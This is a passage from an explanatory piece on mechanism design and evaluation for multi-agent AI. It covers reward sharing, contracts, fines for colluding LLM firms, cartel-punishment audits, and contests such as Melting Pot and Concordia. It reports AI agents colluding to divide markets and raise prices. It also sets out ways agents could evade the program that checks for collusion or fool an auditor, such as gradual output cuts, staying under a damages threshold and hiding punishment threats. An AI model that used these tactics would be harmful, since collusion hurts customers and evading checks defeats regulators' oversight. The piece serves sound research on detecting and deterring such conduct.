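Agents can get a similar result by owning part of each other's rewards. If Ann and Bob each own half of both payoffs, they get 2.5 points each when one defects on the other, exactly as under the first contract. Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, tested several ways of arranging this with learning agents in a prisoner's dilemma:

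| Arrangement | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Each keeps its own reward | Defection |
| The experimenter always splits rewards equally | Cooperation |
| Rewards are split only if both agents choose it | Defection |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | Cooperation, after drifting towards defection |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | Cooperation |

Giving agents the option to share rewards was not enough, because each agent did best by defecting and refusing to share. Tradable shares may have worked better because agents still held them in later rounds. These shares avoid Holmström's team problem because agents split the losses from cooperating as well as the gains. They would not help if part of an agent's effort was not counted in its reward.

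A contract can also bring back the original problem if it pays for something agents can manipulate. If agents in Cleanup pay each other for every piece of waste removed, a cleaner could earn more by letting waste build up before removing it. The contracts for Ann and Bob avoid this only because their moves fully determine their payoffs and nobody can falsify the record.

### Four mechanisms compared

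Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts to repetition, reputation (where agents see each new partner's past moves) and mediation (where agents can let a third party choose for them under a published rule).

A good mediator for a prisoner's dilemma between Ann and Bob cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Ann never does worse by delegating. If Bob delegates, she gets 3 points by delegating too and at most 1 by choosing for herself. If Bob doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for her, which is what she would have chosen anyway.

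The experiment used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without extended reasoning. Each model was told to maximise its own points. For mediation and contracts, the agents wrote proposals and voted on which to use. Every combination of models played three times. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

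| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods game | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
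| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium if future payoffs carry enough weight in the repeated games. For reputation, the full result also requires the earlier partners' records. The large differences in the table therefore come from how the models behaved. The proof doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If everyone else defects and ignores the mediator or contract, an agent gains nothing by acting differently.

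Reputation worked worst. Agents punished recent defectors by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time, but they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Part of this difference may reflect a general decline in cooperation after the first round, since that was the only round in which agents met partners without a history. Even so, agents had little reason to build a good reputation.

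Adding the earlier partners' records to the reputation information lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23, even though these records should help agents recognise justified refusals. Agents also tended to cooperate more under reputation when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A designer who relied on the theory alone could have chosen the wrong settings.

Contracts had the highest average, but the gains were uneven across models. In the public goods game, an agent earns 1 point if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does. Under contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude only 0.85, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Both models' results varied widely between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

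They then simulated selection, with higher-earning models becoming more common over 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 under repetition and to almost exactly 1 under mediation and contracts. This is encouraging because, with these mechanisms, optimisation made cooperation more common. But the simulation only changed the mix of six existing models, none of which could learn a new way to exploit the mechanism. Much of the improvement came from the decline of models such as GPT-4o that used the mechanism badly.

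### Fining firms that divide a market

Designers can also use mechanisms to stop agents from cooperating against outsiders. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms each made two products, and they could collude by each leaving one product mostly to the other firm. The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs.

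The remedy was a "governance graph", a published set of states and rules for moving between them. A program checked the firms' output for signs of collusion. A suspected firm first got a warning, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, and finally a temporary suspension. Firms could return to good standing by changing their behaviour. Collusion stops being profitable if:

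(probability of a sanction) × (loss from the sanction) ≥ gain from colluding

For example, if collusion adds 300 to a firm's profit and leads to a sanction a quarter of the time, the sanction must take away at least 1,200.

| Condition (90 runs each) | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No governance | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Governance graph | 5.6% | 24.4% |

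The governance graph reduced the average level of collusion for all six pairs of firms, but the written ban had no reliable effect. The threat of fines alone was often not enough to deter firms. The program issued 427 fines, and firms in 81 of the 90 runs received at least one warning or penalty.

However, the program looked for some of the same signs that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to judge the results: how far each firm specialised in one product, and how far one firm dominated each product. Both depend on the firms' shares of output, not on total output. In the market that the experiment was based on, each product's price is 100 minus half of total output. Each firm's cost per unit is 40 for one product and 50 for the other. The table compares competition with a cartel in which both firms cut their output of each product by a quarter.

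| | Competition | Every output cut by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | 46.7 and 26.7 | 35 and 20 |
| Price | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,588 |
| Excess specialisation and dominance | 0 | 0 |

The cartel raises prices by 14%, but the study's scale would classify it as "no evidence" of collusion. The program also flagged firms that changed output together or produced unusually similar amounts, so it might flag a sudden cut in output, but a gradual one would be harder to detect.

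The firms had enough information to adapt in this way, because regular notices listed the patterns under review and advised them to diversify their production. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds, and leave testing this to future work. The experiment provides strong evidence that fines reduced market division, but much weaker evidence that buyers got competitive prices.

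### Damages and a new competitor

In the market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, Garra measured collusion by prices, which are closer to what buyers care about. The table shows results for the prompt that had led to higher prices, with seven runs per remedy. On the index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the joint-profit price.

| Remedy | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
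| Warning that a regulator is watching | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

Under the damages rule, each seller lost part of its profit when prices stayed high. The loss depended on how far the seller had overcharged and on an estimated chance of detection. If both sellers kept charging 1.92, each would lose about 16 of its 34 points of profit per round and earn less than at competitive prices.

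The sellers saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed the rule. Sellers who knew the formula could have exploited it. The chance of detection stays at 2% until the average price rises a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price. Two sellers could therefore charge about 1.56 and earn roughly 25.8 each after damages, compared with 22.3 under competition. A regulator could lower the threshold, but would then punish more sellers for ordinary price experiments. It would also need to know the competitive price, which in a real market depends on costs and demand that firms have reason to misreport.

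Adding a third seller had the largest effect and did not depend on detecting collusion. The new seller set random prices close to the old competitive level. Its entry also lowered the competitive price, so the index in the last row uses a new benchmark of 1.39. Both original sellers charged less than that. They had no score to manipulate, but the new seller also had no incentive to collude with them. A profit-seeking competitor might have learned to keep its prices high.

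### Whose welfare the rules serve

A mechanism removes the proxy problem when each agent's payoff depends on its true effect on everyone the designer cares about. The auction for one painting meets this condition if the bidders are separate people, act independently and know what the painting is worth to them. The tax policy and the governance graph solved the problem less completely. They changed agents' incentives, but the results still depended on a formula or a set of warning signs the designer chose.

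A mechanism that works perfectly for its participants can be worse for everyone else. In the first pricing example, a firm that undercuts its rival earns 36.8, while the rival earns 11.8. Suppose the two firms sign a contract that requires a firm that undercuts to pay the other 11. Undercutting now earns 25.8, less than the 33.8 each firm earns when both keep the high price. If one firm undercuts, the other earns 22.8 by keeping its price high, slightly more than the 22.3 it would earn by cutting its price too. Each firm therefore does best by charging the high price, whatever the other does.

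This contract fully solves the prisoner's dilemma between the two firms, and they never have to pay the penalty, but their customers lose more than the firms gain. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support this kind of collusion. Better incentives for the firms can't correct it, because the contract already gives them exactly what they want. Competition law generally prohibits such contracts and makes them unenforceable.

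## How can one test whether a measure still tracks its goal?

Learning agents can keep prices high without a written contract that a competition authority could read, and the prices alone don't show why they are high. Likewise, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators can both produce an unbroken record of cooperation. A tester can tell them apart by making one player defect and seeing whether the other retaliates.

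### Forcing one agent to cheat

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) applies this idea to two markets. One is the two-firm pricing market that Calvano and colleagues used. In the other, traders with private information about an asset can earn more if they all trade cautiously, because large orders move the price against them.

Their audit has four parts:

1. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories, their notes and the random seeds that determine later chance events. In the copy, they replace one agent's action for a single round, for example with a 10% price cut, and let both versions continue.
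2. They run placebos, which are agents that cannot collude, such as a lone trader or an agent that values only the current round. If a placebo reaches the same outcome, the outcome does not require a threat.
3. They change the scale, for example by multiplying all prices by ten. Any equilibrium would keep its place between the competitive and cartel levels, so an agent whose place shifts is probably following a fixed rule.
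4. They test agents already known to punish, to check that the audit detects them.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the tester cuts one firm's price to 1.63. The response is the rival's price cut divided by this first cut, so a rival that also drops to 1.63 has a response of 1. A rival that only maximises its current profit would have a response of 0.29 to 0.44, so a response counts as punishment only if it is larger than that. The first cut must also be unprofitable for the firm that made it. Rivals known to punish passed this check. Q-learning programs, for example, cut their prices by 1.3 times as much as the first firm had.

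Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, against three kinds of rival: a copy of itself, a tit-for-tat player that copied the model's last price, and a cheater that undercut the cartel price by 10% to 25% in about half of all rounds unless a price war deterred it. After training, each agent played against a copy of itself. The table shows one run of each kind, except for the last column. Profit is scaled so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the cartel level, and the gain from cheating is a multiple of one round's competitive profit.

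| Rival during training | Profit with its own copy | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut | Runs in which copies punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 0.10 | 0 | No clear gain or loss | None |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.96 | 0 | +0.39 | 0 of 3 |
| Cheater | 0.96 | 1 | −0.18 | 4 of 9 |

The last two agents charged the same price and earned the same profit. The agent trained against tit-for-tat, which never cuts its price first, learned not to cheat but never learned how to respond to cheating. The agent trained against a cheater learned to match each price cut, as tit-for-tat does, which made cheating unprofitable for its copy. A single seller that experimented with lower prices could therefore break up the first agent's arrangement more easily than the second's.

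The punishment was weak even where it appeared. With only nine runs, the true share of runs with punishment could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Copies still gained from price cuts of up to 5%, and in two runs they undercut each other into a price war.

The agents never learned to start the price war that would have deterred the cheater, because they hardly ever tried it. When Tran and Yu forced it into one in ten of the agents' responses to cheating during training, the agents learned it in all four runs. But in three of those runs, they used it only in situations like those where it had been forced. A tester who makes an agent cheat at one price may therefore learn little about what happens at another.

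The audit also weakens some earlier evidence of collusion. Fish and colleagues had found that a firm's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. A gpt-oss-20b model that valued only the current round showed the same pattern, although it had no reason to punish price cuts. Among nine prompted models that set prices without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished a cut. Other models wrote about price wars but did not start them. GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

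These results come from two simple markets, and the trained models had at most 4 billion parameters. The test also lasts only one round, so an agent that punishes only repeated cheating could escape detection. The tester must also be able to copy the market, so for agents already in use, a regulator would need a realistic replica or a comparison between similar markets.

### Introducing unfamiliar partners

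Agents that train together can adapt so closely to each other that their scores are a poor guide to how they would treat others. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, therefore pairs agents with others they did not train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced it with over 80 test scenarios and reported weaknesses that were not apparent from training scores. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 simulated worlds, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest.

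Researchers can train their agents in these worlds for as long as they like, but the agents meet the test partners only during the test. Agapiou and colleagues built many of these partners with reinforcement learning. For some scenarios, they trained a large group and selected the agents with a particular habit, such as planting green berries. For more complicated behaviour, they trained an agent to do several simple things and wrote a short script to switch between them. One such partner in Cleanup cleans the river only if others are cleaning.

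In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents join. In others they are the minority and have to work out the customs of the group they have joined. The main score is the tested agents' average payoff, excluding their partners' payoffs.

Payoffs differ greatly between worlds, so Agapiou and colleagues rescaled them from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. In a game called Coins, none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate, but their rescaled scores looked good because agents that moved at random did extremely badly. For example, if random agents scored −90, agents that always defect scored 0 and the best agents scored 10, the defectors would get 0.9 after rescaling.

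Averaging over scenarios can also hide a lack of cooperation. Suppose six of ten scenarios can be won without cooperating. An agent that scores 0.9 in those six and 0.2 in the other four averages 0.62. A more cooperative agent that scores 0.5 in the six and 0.7 in the four ranks lower, with an average of 0.58.

Scores in a 2023 contest may not have tracked cooperation well. In the contest, 23 teams entered agents in Melting Pot, and the organisers tested them on 51 unseen scenarios. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond the high score*, 2025) labelled each scenario by the cooperative abilities it required. They then used a statistical model in which an agent's chance of success rises as its ability exceeds what the scenario requires. The top entries were more likely to score well where no cooperative ability was needed, and some lower-ranked agents seemed better at cooperating.

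Although the organisers had hidden the partners, the teams knew the worlds, and the winning team reportedly used fixed rules written for particular worlds. Tešić and colleagues say only that at least one top team may have exploited this knowledge. Their estimates of ability also depend on how well they labelled the scenarios.

The Concordia Contest of 2024 adapted this approach to language model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which agents had to haggle over fruit, organise a strike or negotiate an alliance between villages. Every agent used Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, and the 25 teams wrote only the code around it. The teams knew that the contest would reward finding mutual gains, but not which scenarios or partners would appear in the final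 tests.

The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tailored their agents to those scenarios.

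Smith and colleagues ranked the agents by Elo, a chess rating system in which the gap between two ratings predicts each player's chance of winning. The top agent was rated 1588 and the fourth 1564, a gap that gives the leader a 53% chance of winning on the usual Elo scale. When the top agents then played each other, the fourth-placed agent came first. The previous leader came last of six, behind the baseline agent, which had ranked 16th in the first round.

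The top of the final ranking depended more on who the partners were than on the ranking formula. Three of the four alternative formulas also put the first-round leader first or joint first.

An entrant can exploit this dependence by adding agents that help it. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, so each wins half of its matches. If B's designer enters nine more copies of C, B wins 10 of its 11 matches and A wins only one. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), which compares ways to rank agents, points to a remedy called Nash averaging. This method weights opponents by their role in an equilibrium, so the ten copies of C would together carry the weight of one, and the three designs would stay level. The Concordia Contest used a simpler remedy and disqualified multiple entries from the same participant.

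### Making changes that should not matter

A tester can also keep the game and the partners the same and change only how the instructions describe them. Ye, Cao and colleagues did this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Two copies of a model played each other 30 times in each condition. Both had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, described in plain prose, a bulleted list or a table.

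GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the prose version and 23.0% with the list. Its average payoff fell by about 1.5 points a round. Ye and colleagues also described the game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and varied how they displayed the history of play. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation from each kind of change, in percentage points.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
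|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Chance could explain Gemini's 9.0 and all of the differences in the last row except GPT-5.2's. The effects of the persona's format are too large to attribute to chance. A designer comparing GPT-5.2 with a model that cooperates 60% of the time in every format would find GPT-5.2 far more cooperative in one format and far less cooperative in another.

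Tests against fixed opponents would have understated the problem. Switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played its own copy, but by an average of 27 points when it played four simple programs, including tit-for-tat and a constant defector. This is probably because each copy responds to the other's extra defections. Playing against a copy also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek.

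Some changes to the wording could reasonably affect behaviour. For example, an agent told that a game is a moral test has arguably learned something new about what its designer wants. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) drew on the same experiments in an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They recommend that researchers state in advance what they are claiming and which changes should leave the claim intact. They answer the objection that such audits are expensive by asking for fewer tests of exploratory claims and more of claims that could guide policy.

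A stable result can still be bad, since a model that always defects would pass every one of these tests, and so would one that always cooperates and lets anyone exploit it. To find out whether a model has learned the intended skill, the tester also has to change the facts of the game, as Malenfant did to expose the shortcut in Muse's prompts.

### Keeping several scores

Each of these tests covers something the others omit, so a designer will usually need several. Other players' payoffs are an obvious addition. Agapiou and colleagues suggest checking whether the background partners earn less after the tested agents arrive, and whether they share any gain or loss equally. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the two groups' payoffs in each world and supports using more measures than the tested agents' average. These comparisons include only players in the simulation,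 so if the agents' customers are not in it, the designer has to calculate their losses separately.

Averaging the measures can undo the benefit of having more than one. In Lee's markets with four sellers, the Claude sellers' profit gain was 0.79 and the buyers' index was 0.21, for an average of 0.50. The market with one model from each provider scored 0.02 and 0.94, for an average of 0.48. A designer who weighted both measures equally would have preferred the Claude market, even though it was much closer to a cartel. If the designer had first rejected every market with a buyers' index below 0.6, they would have chosen the mixed market instead. Setting a minimum for each measure prevents high profits from making up for harm to buyers, although someone has to decide what the minimum should be.

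A designer can also keep one measure out of training and use it only as a check. If half of an agent's lead over the average came from luck, as in the earlier calculation, the agent would on average lose that half in a second trial with new partners, and the drop would reveal the error. This works only if the two measures have different errors. If neither trial measures what happens to the customers, the two scores can match perfectly even when the customers are worse off.

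Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, compared a team of language model agents with a single agent. They optimised prompts for the team's planner, executor and critic, then tested the team on new household tasks in a simulated home. The team succeeded in 76.9% of them, slightly more than the single optimised agent's 75.4%, but chance could easily explain the difference. The success rate also doesn't show that the team used 1.8 times as many model calls, or that its planner and critic had little influence on what it did.

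### When the test becomes the target

Any test that people use to choose agents is itself a proxy, so designers may start to optimise for it. Tran and Yu acknowledge that designers can learn from their audit what auditors look for, but they judge that the benefit to regulators outweighs this risk.

How much damage this does depends on what an agent has to give up to pass. Suppose two firms in the standard pricing market both charge 1.92, and each ignores a single cut to 1.47 but charges 1.47 forever after two cuts in a row. If an auditor forced one firm to cut for one round, that firm would earn 36.8 instead of 33.8 and its rival would not respond, so the audit would find no punishment. Yet a firm that undercut permanently would soon be back at the competitive profit of 22.3. Hiding the threat this way would let either firm cut in every second round without being punished. It would average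 35.3 and leave its rival with 22.8, barely more than the competitive profit. An auditor could also expose the threat by sometimes forcing two cuts in a row.

A tester can make a test harder to anticipate by changing the partners, the payoffs or the length of the forced deviation each time. The Concordia organisers varied the time, place and number of players between practice and final scenarios, but all the final scenarios came from the same five basic situations. The Melting Pot winner used fixed rules, which suggests that designers can exploit whatever stays constant.

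Limiting the number of attempts, like stopping training early, can end the search before it reaches a harmful solution. During the practice phase, each Concordia team could submit an agent for scoring only once every 24 hours, or about 60 times in two months, though teams could also run the practice scenarios on their own computers, where the limit did not apply. Muse had needed at least 263 evaluations to find its shortcut. A limit does less to prevent luck from inflating the best score. If a team submits 60 equally good agents, and luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score will be about 0.12 too high on average. With 1,000 submissions, it would be about 0.16 too high. Scoring the best agent again on a fresh test removes the whole error in both cases.

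Keeping a test secret protects it for longer, but prevents outsiders from checking whether it measures what its designers claim. Smith and colleagues kept the final scenarios hidden during the contest and published them afterwards. Other researchers can now repeat the evaluation and look for mistakes in it, but anyone building a new agent can also see those scenarios in advance.
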